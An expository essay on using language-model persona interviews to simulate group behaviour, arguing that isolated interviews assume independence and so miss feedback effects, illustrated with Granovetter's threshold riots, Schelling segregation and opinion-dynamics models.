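# Simulating Collective Behaviour with Language Models: What One-on-One Interviews Leave Out

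## What does a one-on-one simulated interview do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict text. Given the start of a document, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, and repeats the process. If the start describes a person and ends with a question, the continuation can serve as that person's answer. Researchers and companies use LLMs this way to stand in for survey respondents, customers, students and experimental subjects, mainly because simulating people is much faster and cheaper than studying real ones. Survey researchers often call this silicon sampling.

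In most of this work, researchers question each simulated person separately and then add up the answers. The simulated people do not hear, copy, persuade or bargain with one another. That may not matter for some purposes, but people also hope to use simulations to predict things that groups do together, such as protests, panics and swings of opinion, which may depend mostly on contact between members. How much the separate interviews miss depends on exactly what they compute.

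### How a simulated interview is made

Suppose a town council plans to close the hospital, and a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 residents would join a protest march on Saturday. To simulate one interview, she writes a persona prompt, which is text that describes one resident and tells a language model to answer as that person would. She adds the question and the permitted answers (yes or no), sends everything to the model, and records the answer. She repeats this for each resident in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't see the other answers, and then reports the share who said yes.

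The description can be brief or detailed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) describe the standard procedure in order to criticise it. Their version gives the model six facts about each person: race, sex, age, education, income and party. The prompts in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) contain 14 demographic variables from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and open with a passage adapted from the script that the survey's human interviewers read.

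A more detailed description also includes what the person has said on other subjects. Argyle and colleagues used this kind of description when they proposed silicon sampling, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Argyle's group took 12 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies survey and built one "silicon individual" for every human respondent. They then had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, predict each of a respondent's answers from the other eleven.

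In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated voice interviewer to ask 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on society. The interviews lasted about two hours each and produced some 6,500 words per participant. The researchers then simulated every participant in five ways: from demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript combined.

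In the current version of the study, the prompt to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 begins with a standing instruction to "Answer each survey question exactly as this person would". The rest of the prompt contains the materials about the person, up to four questions with their answer options, and a reply template with one field per question. The reply must repeat an option word for word or give a number in the allowed range, so that a program can read it. If the materials include the person's survey answers, the researchers first delete the answers to the questions they are about to ask.

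Each separate run of a model on its own input is an *instance*. All instances of one model share the same learned weights, the numbers fixed by training, and by default they share nothing else. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface is stateless unless a developer chooses otherwise, so a program has to resend the whole earlier conversation to continue it. The instance that answers for resident 412 therefore has no access to what another instance returned for resident 411 unless somebody programs that contact by copying text from one instance's output into the other's input.

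Researchers differ over how much a simulated resident should remember from one question to the next. By default, *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for survey simulation, adds each question and answer to the prompt before the next question, so that later answers can fit earlier ones. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead wipes the agent's memory after every question, because earlier questions are known to affect later answers in human surveys too. Both approaches concern memory within one resident, and neither lets one resident affect another.

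### What independence means

Write $z_i$ for the description of resident $i$, $q$ for the question, and $Y_i$ for the recorded answer. Given that description and question, the model returns answer $y$ with some probability $p(y \mid z_i, q)$. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, formalise simulated surveys in much this way: they draw profiles from a synthetic population and feed them to the model, and the chance of a given answer depends on the profile and the question alone. With $n$ residents, each in a fresh context, the probability of a whole set of answers is then a product:

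$$P(Y_1=y_1,\dots,Y_n=y_n \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid z_i,q)$$

Each factor contains only one resident's description and answer, so learning that resident 411 said yes does not change the probability that resident 412 says yes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town has 400 students who each say yes with probability 0.6 and 600 other residents who each say yes with probability 0.1. The expected number of marchers is 240 + 60 = 300. Because the answers are independent, their variances add up to 150 (400 × 0.24 + 600 × 0.09), and the standard deviation is about 12. If the researcher repeats all 1,000 interviews many times, about 19 totals in 20 will lie between 275 and 325.

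In a different town, a march might stop at 50 people or grow to 550, with equal chances. The average is again 300, but under the product formula both outcomes lie about 17 standard deviations from it and so would almost never happen. Giving people different probabilities does not help, because the total number of yeses from 1,000 independent answers with an average of 300 cannot have a standard deviation above about 14.5. In this town it is 250.

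The simulated answers are independent only given the profiles. Two friends who are both students each have a 0.6 chance of saying yes, against 0.1 for a resident who is not a student, so yeses can cluster among friends even though no simulated friend has influenced another. Profiles can also reflect past social influence, as when a woman explains in her transcript that her union changed her politics. An isolated interview leaves out any influence residents would have on each other between now and Saturday.

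Independence has nothing to do with accuracy, since the product formula holds even when every $p(y \mid z_i,q)$ is badly wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that simulating more respondents narrows the estimate around the model's average, which may not be the human average. Because the instances share their weights, a slant in the model can also tilt all 1,000 answers the same way without any resident having heard from another. Jang and colleagues even dispute that a call to a present-day model is a random draw in any useful sense, but neighbours still can't influence an answer that never varies.

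A researcher can break independence by accident. To save requests, they might put ten profiles into one request and let the model write all ten sets of answers in one stretch of text. The model then produces the third resident's answers with the first two residents' answers in its context. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, proposes a standard for this case called "request-partition invariance", which requires that dividing the same profiles differently among requests not materially change the population figures the researcher wants to estimate. The way these models generate text does not guarantee this. The resulting dependence also does not simulate social influence, since real residents do not read the questionnaires of whoever precedes them in a file before filling in their own.

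### Three designs

Simulations of groups differ in what else the researcher lets into a resident's prompt, and three designs cover most of them.

In the **isolated interview**, the prompt contains the description and the question, and the product formula applies as it stands. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies this kind of work as "individual simulation", which it describes as not involving interaction between agents. An agent here is an LLM instance, or a series of them, that acts as one simulated person. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), for example, each simulated participant gives a single response and the researchers aggregate the responses.

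In a **conditional interview**, the researcher adds a statement about what other people have done or said and asks for a response to it. She might write "About 200 people from your neighbourhood have said they will march" and then ask resident 412 the same question as before. If $s$ stands for the statement, the model now returns an answer with probability $p(y \mid z_i,q,s)$. By varying the number of neighbours in $s$ from 0 to 900, she can trace how each resident's chance of joining changes with the size of the crowd, which she can't learn from isolated interviews. But she invented the 200 neighbours, so no simulated neighbour has to have said anything, and resident 412's answer isn't passed to anyone. With $s$ fixed, the 1,000 answers are again independent, and the product formula holds with $s$ added to every factor.

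*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of LLM-based social simulations, calls it "pseudo-interaction" when a study puts a sentence such as "10 others chose A" into one agent's prompt and treats the result as group behaviour. The label is fair where a study claims to have observed a crowd, but such a conditional interview is a sensible way to ask how one person would respond to a crowd's choices.

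With **peer-to-peer interaction**, each agent's actions reach other agents and can change what they do next. For example, resident 411 posts in a neighbourhood chat that she is going, the program copies her message into the prompts of the residents who read that chat, and one of them replies that the police will be there. Let $h_{i,t}$ be everything that has reached resident $i$ before step $t$, which consists partly of what other residents did at earlier steps. The resident's next action has probability $p(y_{i,t} \mid z_i, q, h_{i,t})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all residents and steps still gives the probability of the whole history, but the residents can no longer be simulated separately. Resident 412's probabilities now depend on resident 411's messages, so the program has to generate those messages first.

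This design requires the researcher to specify many things that an interview doesn't. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) uses the term "interaction kernel" for the specification of who can affect whom, through what channels, and how contact updates lasting states such as beliefs, relationships and resources. For the march, the researcher must decide who belongs to which chat, who speaks first, and how much each resident remembers on Saturday of what she read on Tuesday. Li and Tao add that many group outcomes come more from the surroundings than from talk. A feed that ranks posts by popularity, or a rule that bans marches in the town centre, can change turnout even if no resident's views change.

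Some studies fall between one-on-one interviews and simulated interaction. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) simulates opinion on mobility policy, with one agent for each survey respondent. The agents state their preferences in rounds. After each round, the program adds up the answers into national and state-level figures for support, which go into the next round's prompts. This is a repeated conditional interview in which the statement $s$ comes from the agents' own answers. Those answers are independent within a round and dependent across rounds, so the agents do influence each other, but only through the aggregate figures. The PIMMUR audit's definition of interaction doesn't settle whether this qualifies. It includes reactions to an environment that other agents have shaped, which would let these agents in, but excludes reactions to "researcher-provided statistical aggregates",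 which might keep them out.

*Too Human to Model* (2025) takes the example of 100 agents who talk once a year about whether to adopt a new technology. It argues that the talk is unnecessary because the program could tell each agent the latest price and the number of neighbours who have adopted. A well-chosen count could replace the conversation in this way, unless people's decisions depend on which neighbours have adopted and what those neighbours say about the technology.

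A shared outcome is not enough to make a design interactive. Park and colleagues included a public goods game, in which each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. Each player's earnings depend on what the other three choose, but the choices don't affect one another, because everyone fills in a form alone and the researchers matched participants only afterwards to work out a bonus payment. In the trust game, the second player decides how much of the money sent by the first to return, so that choice has the form of a conditional interview.

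### Interviews as a measuring tool

Researchers also use interviews in simulations where agents interact, but there the aim is to track what the agents think and do. In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) built a virtual town where a murder has taken place. One agent starts with a memory of seeing the culprit flee with a bloody knife. The agents move about and talk, and the researchers then interview them to find out how far the testimony has spread and whom each agent suspects. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), agents on a simulated social network answer structured questions at every step, such as whether they have held back an opinion for fear of how others would react. AgentSociety, a platform of simulated citizens that *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) examines, has built-in survey and interview functions.

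From outside, the two uses look identical: one agent, one question, one recorded answer. Suppose the researcher asks all 1,000 residents about the march on Monday, lets them talk until Friday, and asks again. She puts Friday's question to each resident in private, exactly as she did on Monday. Yet Friday's answers are not independent given the original descriptions, since each resident's prompt now includes a week of other people's messages. The interaction is the simulation, and the interview is a thermometer. (It can disturb what it measures. If the program stores Monday's question in the agents' memories, they may spend the week discussing a march that none of them would have brought up.)

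### The question, stated precisely

A set of isolated interviews gives the probability of each answer for each resident, given that resident's description. From these probabilities the researcher can compute anything that depends only on residents taken one at a time, such as the share who privately favour marching, or how that share differs between students and pensioners. Turnout on Saturday depends on what the same 1,000 people do after a week of watching one another, so it can't be computed from these probabilities alone.

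A forecast of turnout can therefore fail in two ways. The individual probabilities may be wrong because the model misjudges what people like resident 412 would answer. Or the probabilities may all be right, but the product formula does not describe the town. Better descriptions and better models help with the first problem but not the second, because the formula comes from the design of the interview. This raises the question of which group outcomes are determined by the separate probabilities $p(y \mid z_i,q)$, and which could differ between two towns with identical interview results.

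## When does a group's behaviour differ from the sum of its members' answers?

A researcher can find the share of residents who oppose closing the hospital by counting the opponents and dividing by 1,000. The sociologist James Coleman argued in *Foundations of Social Theory* that a social system's behaviour is the sum of its members' behaviour only in isolated cases. He criticised a family of theories of revolution in which improving conditions can frustrate people (for instance, because their hopes rise faster than their incomes), frustration makes them aggressive, and a revolution follows. These theories get from aggression to revolution by adding up angry individuals, but a revolution also takes organisation, and the people in it act on what others have just done, so a country full of angry people may still not have one.

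### Totals, fixed rules and feedback

The share of residents who oppose the closure today is the number opposed divided by the number of residents. If the model gives each resident the right probability of opposing it, the expected share is also right, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds even if friends tend to agree with one another.

Other outcomes come from applying a fixed rule to totals. Suppose the town elects one councillor from each of three wards, with 100 voters per ward. A party that wants to save the hospital gets 55 votes in two of the wards and 10 in the third, so it wins two of the three seats with 40% of the vote. A researcher who has each resident's ward and voting intention can calculate this without having the residents talk to each other. She needs more accuracy than she would for a plain total, because if the model understates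 the party's support by six votes in every ward, the forecast falls from two seats to none.

Fixed rules can produce strange results. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Condorcet paradox, a voting cycle that nobody could find by averaging the voters' preferences. Suppose one voter ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle, although no member's do. In a sense, only a group can produce this cycle, but it follows entirely from the three separate ballots.

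Turnout at the march is harder because it involves feedback: each person's act depends on what others do. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) lists many such decisions. Workers deciding whether to strike watch how many colleagues have committed, since it is risky to be one of a few strikers. People sit through a boring lecture until enough others have left. An election applies a fixed rule to the votes on polling day, but it can also involve feedback, because during the campaign some voters look at whom others are backing so as not to waste their vote.

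Isolated interviews yield only $p(y \mid z_i, q)$. To predict a feedback outcome, the researcher needs $p(y \mid z_i, q, s)$ for every crowd $s$ that might form, and she needs to know which other people resident $i$ can see. She can't recover either from the isolated answers. A resident who says yes to "Will you march on Saturday?" may mean that she would go alone, or that she expects half her street to be there. In the second case, her answer relies on her own forecast of turnout, which is what the researcher hoped to predict from the interviews.

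### Granovetter's crowd

In Granovetter's model, a group's behaviour can depend heavily on information that one-on-one interviews leave out. He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group they would have to see join first. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. Thresholds differ between people. Someone with a threshold of 0%, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot alone, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100%.

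Write $r(t)$ for the share of the crowd that has joined by round $t$, and $F(x)$ for the share of the crowd whose threshold is $x$ or lower. If 60% have joined so far, next round's rioters are exactly the people whose thresholds are 60% or lower. So, by the definition of a threshold,

$$r(t+1)=F[r(t)]$$

The riot stops growing when $F(r)=r$, that is, when everyone whose threshold the crowd has met is already in it.

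Suppose there are 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows by one person a round until all 100 have joined.

If the man with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, so the riot would end with one person. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51.

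If a researcher had privately asked each of these 200 people beforehand, "Would you riot if nobody else did?", she would have got one yes from each crowd, despite their opposite outcomes. Inferring the members' dispositions from the outcome fails too. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone "demented troublemaker", when the two crowds differ by one person's threshold. Schelling (1971), writing about how neighbourhoods become segregated, likewise warned that one usually can't infer individual motives from aggregate patterns.

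Nor does it help to ask people what they think is right. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law and did not especially want to. In the group, though, none of them could admit this without losing status, so each had a low threshold for joining in a car theft. Adding up the boys' private opinions would have suggested that they would steal few cars. (Their thresholds leave something out as well. They would predict the thefts, but only the interviews reveal that most of the boys would rather not have been involved.)

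### The same average with a different spread

The evenly spaced crowd looks contrived because it needs exactly one person at every step, so Granovetter also gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25, treating anything below zero as zero. He varied only the standard deviation, which measures the thresholds' spread around the mean. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

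With a standard deviation of 12, just below the jump, about 2 people in 100 start rioting on their own. They bring the total to about 3, and the additions then get smaller until the riot stalls at 4. With a standard deviation of 13, just above the jump, about 3 people start on their own, and the total then goes 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94, 100. This riot also grows by only one or two people at a time for several rounds, but the slightly wider spread gives just enough people single-digit thresholds to keep it going. Once the total gets near 25, where thresholds are most common, each newcomer brings in several more.

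The jump is easy to see on a graph of $F(r)$ against $r$. The curve is S-shaped, and the riot stops where it first meets the diagonal line $F(r)=r$. Below the critical spread, the curve crosses the diagonal at a low point, again in the middle and again near the top, and the riot gets stuck at the low crossing. At about 12.2 the low and middle crossings merge, so the curve just touches the line. Beyond that there is a gap, and the only crossing left is the one near 100. (If the spread keeps growing, the final number falls back towards 50, because in the limit half the thresholds lie below 0 and the other half above 100.)

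Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but found no obvious sociological explanation for it. A minor fluctuation in who turned up might trigger it, and that fluctuation would be so small compared with its effect that nobody would identify it as the cause.

This matters for simulated people because a model can get the average person right and the differences between people wrong. In the example, if the real town has a standard deviation of 13 and the simulated one has 12, the forecast is 4 rioters instead of 100. Simulated people are likely to vary too little. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 LLM-based social simulations and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied, and most of those reported less variation than among humans.

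Granovetter reports one test of the threshold idea on real decisions. In a 1977 dissertation, David Dozier used records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning, if she did. He inferred each woman's threshold from the order of adoption. Using 18 of the villages, he estimated how thresholds were related to women's other characteristics. He then predicted the thresholds in the other five villages and applied the threshold rule to forecast how many women there would adopt. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, these forecasts were worse than those from ordinary regression, which ignores feedback. When they explained more than half, the forecasts were far better, and many came close to 100% accuracy. Granovetter cautions that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier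 was predicting. Still, the result suggests that adding feedback to a forecast can make it worse if the predictions of individual responses are poor.

### Who sees whom

So far everyone in the square has seen everyone else and given them equal weight. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count double. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined the riot. If he weights everyone equally, he stays out. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. Counting friends twice gives 63 rioting (15 × 2 + 33) and 57 not rioting (5 × 2 + 47). To him 52.5% of the crowd seems to be rioting, so he joins.

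Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth then used a computer to simulate the riot with many different sets of friendships. In the crowd that had stopped at one rioter, friendship made little difference, and the riot rarely grew past five to ten people. In the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, where everyone had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter for most of the settings Danforth tried. The same 100 thresholds can therefore produce 100 rioters or one, depending on who is friends with whom, and no question about a person's own willingness to riot would reveal this.

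People also respond only to what they can see. If women who adopt family planning keep quiet about it, many others in their village may not adopt it because they don't know that enough women have done so to persuade them. And a single number may not describe how someone responds to a crowd. Granovetter's example is a cautious person who joins a riot when half the others have joined, and leaves when the total passes 90% because they fear such a large riot will bring reprisals. With enough people like this, participation may never settle. A researcher would need to know how each person responds to crowds of every size.

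A crowd can appear to move together without any feedback between its members. Granovetter borrows a case from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has begun to rain. In the model's terms, nearly everyone's threshold is 0% or 100%, meaning they will act, or not, whatever anyone else does. The number who act in the first round is then also the final number, and isolated interviews are enough. Granovetter suspects, though, that a few people do check what others are doing about the rain. Whether an outcome needs more than isolated interviews therefore depends on how many people in that situation have thresholds in between, and has little to do with how dramatic the event is.

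### Is the pattern something over and above the people?

Researchers often call results like Granovetter's *emergent*, a word they use in several ways. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that the behaviour of many particles can't simply be extrapolated from the behaviour of a few, and that new properties appear at each level of complexity. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, about 30 years before they managed to explain it.

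Anderson arranged the sciences in a hierarchy from particle physics up through biology and psychology to the social sciences, and insisted that none is merely the one below it applied. He allowed, though, that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and in cultures, except that in both, taking a system apart is often fruitful and building it up from its parts is close to impossible. His essay therefore supports a general suspicion of treating a group as the sum of its members, but gives no test for when doing so will fail.

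The philosopher Mark Bedau gives a sharper definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts, the starting point and any outside influences, but only by simulation, applying the rules step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells grows into changing shapes and sends out small patterns that move across the grid. Bedau wrote that the only way anyone knew to find out whether this growth ever ends was to run the game and watch. He attributed this to the system rather than to human limits, since even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

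By this definition, Granovetter's basic riot is not weakly emergent, even if its outcome is surprising, because the graph gives the final number without a simulation. The version with friendships is a better candidate. Danforth turned to simulation because repeated attempts to derive its results with algebra had failed. But those failures don't prove that no shortcut exists, as Bedau's definition requires. Isolated interviews can therefore miss an outcome produced by feedback even when it isn't emergent in his sense. Many modellers use the word more loosely, for any stable group pattern that arises from interaction between individuals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to reserve it for systems whose parts together carry information that no part carries separately.

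Joshua Epstein (1999), who builds agent-based models (computer models in which many individuals follow stated rules and affect one another), would rather drop the word "emergence". He argues that when a computer produces a pattern from rules, it has in effect deduced the pattern from them, so nothing mysterious is left over. He was answering a group of British philosophers of the 1920s. One of them, C. D. Broad, held that some properties of a whole could not, even in theory, be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other combinations. Broad's example was the bond between hydrogen and oxygen, which quantum mechanics was close to explaining by the end of the decade.

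Bedau could accept most of this. He also rejects the stronger claim that wholes have causal powers of their own, which he calls "uncomfortably like magic", and he defines weakly emergent patterns as derivable, though "only by simulation". The remaining dispute is whether the need for simulation is a real feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* takes up some critics' objection that it reflects only what people are able to know.

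Epstein concedes, however, that his argument depends on what goes into the description of each individual. He considers the claim that no description of the individual bee can explain the hive, and replies that a bee's rules for interacting with other bees are part of what makes it a bee. If the description gets those rules right, the hive follows. He adds that the parts also have to be "hooked up right". So the pattern is computable from the individuals only if each description includes how that individual responds to others, and the program also contains the connections between them. Isolated interviews provide neither. Broad's claim that one can't deduce the whole from the parts in isolation was wrong about chemistry, but it fairly describes the position of a researcher who has asked 1,000 people the same question without mentioning anyone else.

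Even the right rules and connections may not be enough to forecast what a group will do. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will happen. In an example from Granovetter, exactly 1% of people in a large city have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. On average such a crowd has the same mix of thresholds as the one in which everybody riots. But 37% of the time it contains no instigator and nothing happens, and another 14% of the time it contains one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so one person riots alone. A second city with the same mix of people could have a large riot on the same evening. Someone who knew every resident's threshold, but not who would be in the square that night, could only give the odds of a riot.

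## What have agent-based models shown about interaction?

In December 1947, the sociologist Herbert Blumer objected to studying public opinion through isolated interviews. Many people took the success of polls at predicting elections as proof that they measured public opinion in general. Blumer replied in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, a conference paper published in 1948, that polling treats society as "only an aggregation of disparate individuals".

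Suppose a poll in a town finds that 70% of residents oppose closing the hospital. The councillors may care more that the nurses' union is planning a strike, or that a local bishop has written to every parish. In Blumer's account, public opinion forms as unions, trade associations, churches and other organised groups take positions and press them on officials. Their leaders often speak for members who are indifferent or disagree. Officials weigh each view by who holds it and what those people are likely to do. A poll counts an archbishop and an itinerant labourer once each, and doesn't show whether either of them will act.

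Blumer assumed, for the sake of argument, that every answer in the poll was accurate. He objected to adding the answers up, so better interviewing would not fix the problem he saw. He accepted adding up for some things, including voting, buying toothpaste and going to the cinema. Every ballot has the same weight, so a sample of separate individuals is well suited to forecasting a vote.

The *Source Book For Social Psychology* (1927) reports that the psychologist Floyd Allport was "very insistent" that public opinion was nothing but a collection of individual opinions. But Blumer's view that it was something more lasted. Barton (1968), in *Bringing Society Back In*, compared the random-sample survey to a meat grinder because it tears people out of their social surroundings and guarantees that nobody in the study interacts with anybody else in it.

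Blumer had no alternative method. He thought that such a method would need a model of how opinion forms, and admitted that nobody had one.

### Voters who talk and voters who don't

By 1960 social scientists were simulating voters on computers. The Simulmatics Corporation sorted the American electorate into 480 types to advise John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. The data came from surveys of more than 100,000 voters, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review, gives "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female" as an example of a type and presents the project as a forerunner of using LLMs to stand in for social groups.

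The campaign mainly wanted to know whether Kennedy's Catholicism would cost him the election. The researchers wrote rules for how many voters of each type would change sides over religion, calculated each type's vote, and weighted the types by their numbers in each state. The firm concluded that the issue had already done most of its damage, and that open bigotry would bring Kennedy extra votes from people who resented it. Although this forecast is about how some voters would react to others, the simulated voters did not react to one another. The researchers had written the reaction into the rules for each type, much as an interviewer writes it into the prompt in a conditional interview.

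The simulation worked quite well. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson, two of the project's scientists, reported a correlation of 0.82 between its results and Kennedy's actual vote across the states, even though it used no survey data later than 1958. This fits Blumer's position, since he had conceded the case of elections.

Abelson then built a model of the other kind with Alex Bernstein. Their 1963 model simulated a town's referendum on adding fluoride to its water. Each citizen had a position on the issue and a level of interest in it. Each week of a ten-week campaign, citizens took in arguments from the local media and then talked to their acquaintances, which could change both their positions and their interest. The final vote depended on who had talked to whom. According to CoMSES's *An extended replication of Abelson's and Bernstein's community referendum simulation*, researchers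 often cited this model but seldom analysed it in detail. The replication, by Klaus Troitzsch, can run past the tenth week to see whether opinions ever settle.

The two approaches grew into separate fields. The economist Guy Orcutt proposed the first in *A New Type of Socio-Economic System* (1957). Economists of the time modelled a nation's income or spending as one large quantity, but Orcutt wanted to simulate a large sample of people, households and firms and add up the results. Researchers now call this microsimulation. Governments use it to estimate, for example, what a rise in child benefit would cost. A program calculates the new payment for each household in a survey and adds up the payments. More elaborate versions age the population year by year, giving each person some probability of having a child, losing a job or dying. Orcutt's plan allowed units to affect one another, but in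 most later microsimulations they do so only rarely, for example when two simulated people pair up to marry.

Agent-based modellers usually focus on the rules by which one agent affects another, and their agents are often invented and very simple. Their models are therefore more often used to test whether a rule could produce a particular pattern, while microsimulation can estimate how much real households would gain from a policy.

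A set of isolated LLM interviews is a microsimulation that uses a language model instead of a table of probabilities. It has the strengths of that method, including its suitability for estimating totals, but like other microsimulations of this kind, it leaves out interaction between people.

### A small town that segregates

Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods is probably the best-known agent-based model, and he first ran it without a computer. In *On Letting a Computer Help with the Work*, a guide to programming the model, Schelling (1972) still hoped that his readers had experimented with it by hand.

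In one small agent-based model, six residents of type X and six of type O live on a grid of 16 squares, where dots mark empty homes. A resident's neighbours are the people on the adjoining squares, including diagonals. A resident is content if at least half of their neighbours share their type. A discontented resident moves to the nearest empty square that would make them content, counting distance along rows and columns.

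```
Before         After
X O X O        O O X .
O . . X        O . X X
X . . O        . O X X
O X O X        O O . X
```

At the start nobody is content. Each corner resident has two neighbours, both of the other type, and everyone else has one neighbour in three of their own type. Residents take turns from left to right and top to bottom, so the X in the top left corner moves first. It goes to the empty square diagonally below, where it has two X neighbours and two O neighbours, which is enough. The O beside that corner now has only one O among its three neighbours, so it moves into the corner the X left. After eight moves everyone is content, and the town has split into an O side and an X side.

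Before the moves, on average 22% of a resident's neighbours were of their own type. Afterwards, 81% were, although everyone would have settled for 50%. Each move changes both the neighbourhood a resident leaves and the one they join, so it can make other people discontented or attract more of the same type.

A survey could have asked all 12 residents what mix they would accept, received 12 truthful answers of "half and half", and failed to predict the outcome. The answers are still useful because they supply the model's rule. In 1991, William Clark replaced Schelling's invented preferences with ones that Americans had reported in surveys. The reported preferences had a different shape from Schelling's, but they also made a stable mixed neighbourhood unlikely.

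### Copying and averaging

Robert Axelrod's *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997) examines why differences remain if people become more alike when they interact. In his model, each village on a grid has a culture, a list of, say, five features such as language, religion and style of dress, each with one of ten possible values. At each step the program picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. They interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, the first village copies its neighbour's value for one feature on which they differ.

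Two villages that agree on four features out of five will probably soon agree on all five, and two that agree on none never interact. Local agreement spreads until every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and then nothing more can happen. On a grid of 100 villages with five features and ten values, Axelrod found about three distinct cultural regions left on average. With 15 values for each feature there were about 20, because neighbours were less likely to have anything in common at the start. More features had the opposite effect, since each is another chance to share something. The location of the borders depends on the random order of the meetings, so a researcher who knew every village's starting culture still couldn't draw the final map. (In the naming game, a related model, pairs of agents try to match each other's word for an object, and the whole group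 can end up with one word.)

Modellers of opinion faced the same puzzle. If people keep moving towards the average opinion of those around them, a connected group ends in agreement. In 1964 Abelson asked what assumptions would lead a community to split into two camps, as real ones often do. One answer, from bounded-confidence models, is that people ignore opinions too far from their own.

Write $x_i(t)$ for person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, as a number from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ for the confidence limit, the largest difference at which one person still takes another seriously. In the model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, everyone moves at once to the average of all the opinions within their limit, including their own:

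$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad N_i(t)=\{j:|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose three residents rate their support for closing the hospital at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they listen only to people within 0.25 of their own rating, the two lower residents both move to their average, 0.2. The third is 0.3 from the nearest of them and stays at 0.6, so the group remains split. With a limit of 0.35, the middle resident and the third also listen to each other. The ratings become 0.2, 0.33 and 0.45, all within the limit, and in the next round everyone moves to 0.33. A poll taken beforehand would give the same results in both cases.

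Larger groups behave similarly. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents with random opinions. The agents ended with dozens of separate opinions when the limit was 0.01, two camps when it was 0.15 and consensus when it was 0.25.

Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues (2000) used meetings between two people instead. If persons $i$ and $j$ meet and their opinions differ by less than $\varepsilon$, each moves some fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other:

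$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\mu(x_j-x_i),\qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j+\mu(x_i-x_j)$$

With $\mu=0.5$, they both move to the midpoint between their opinions. If opinions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, the number of large camps at the end is roughly $1/(2\varepsilon)$, so a limit of 0.5 gives one camp and a limit of 0.1 gives about five. The speed $\mu$ mostly affects how long this takes.

The 2023 survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* lists consensus, fragmentation, two opposed camps and extremism among the results of Deffuant's rule and its variants. A model that can produce all of these explains little until somebody measures $\varepsilon$ in real people. One way to try is a conditional interview, in which the interviewer shows a person opinions at various distances from their own and records whether their opinion changes.

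### Does it matter whether the individuals are realistic?

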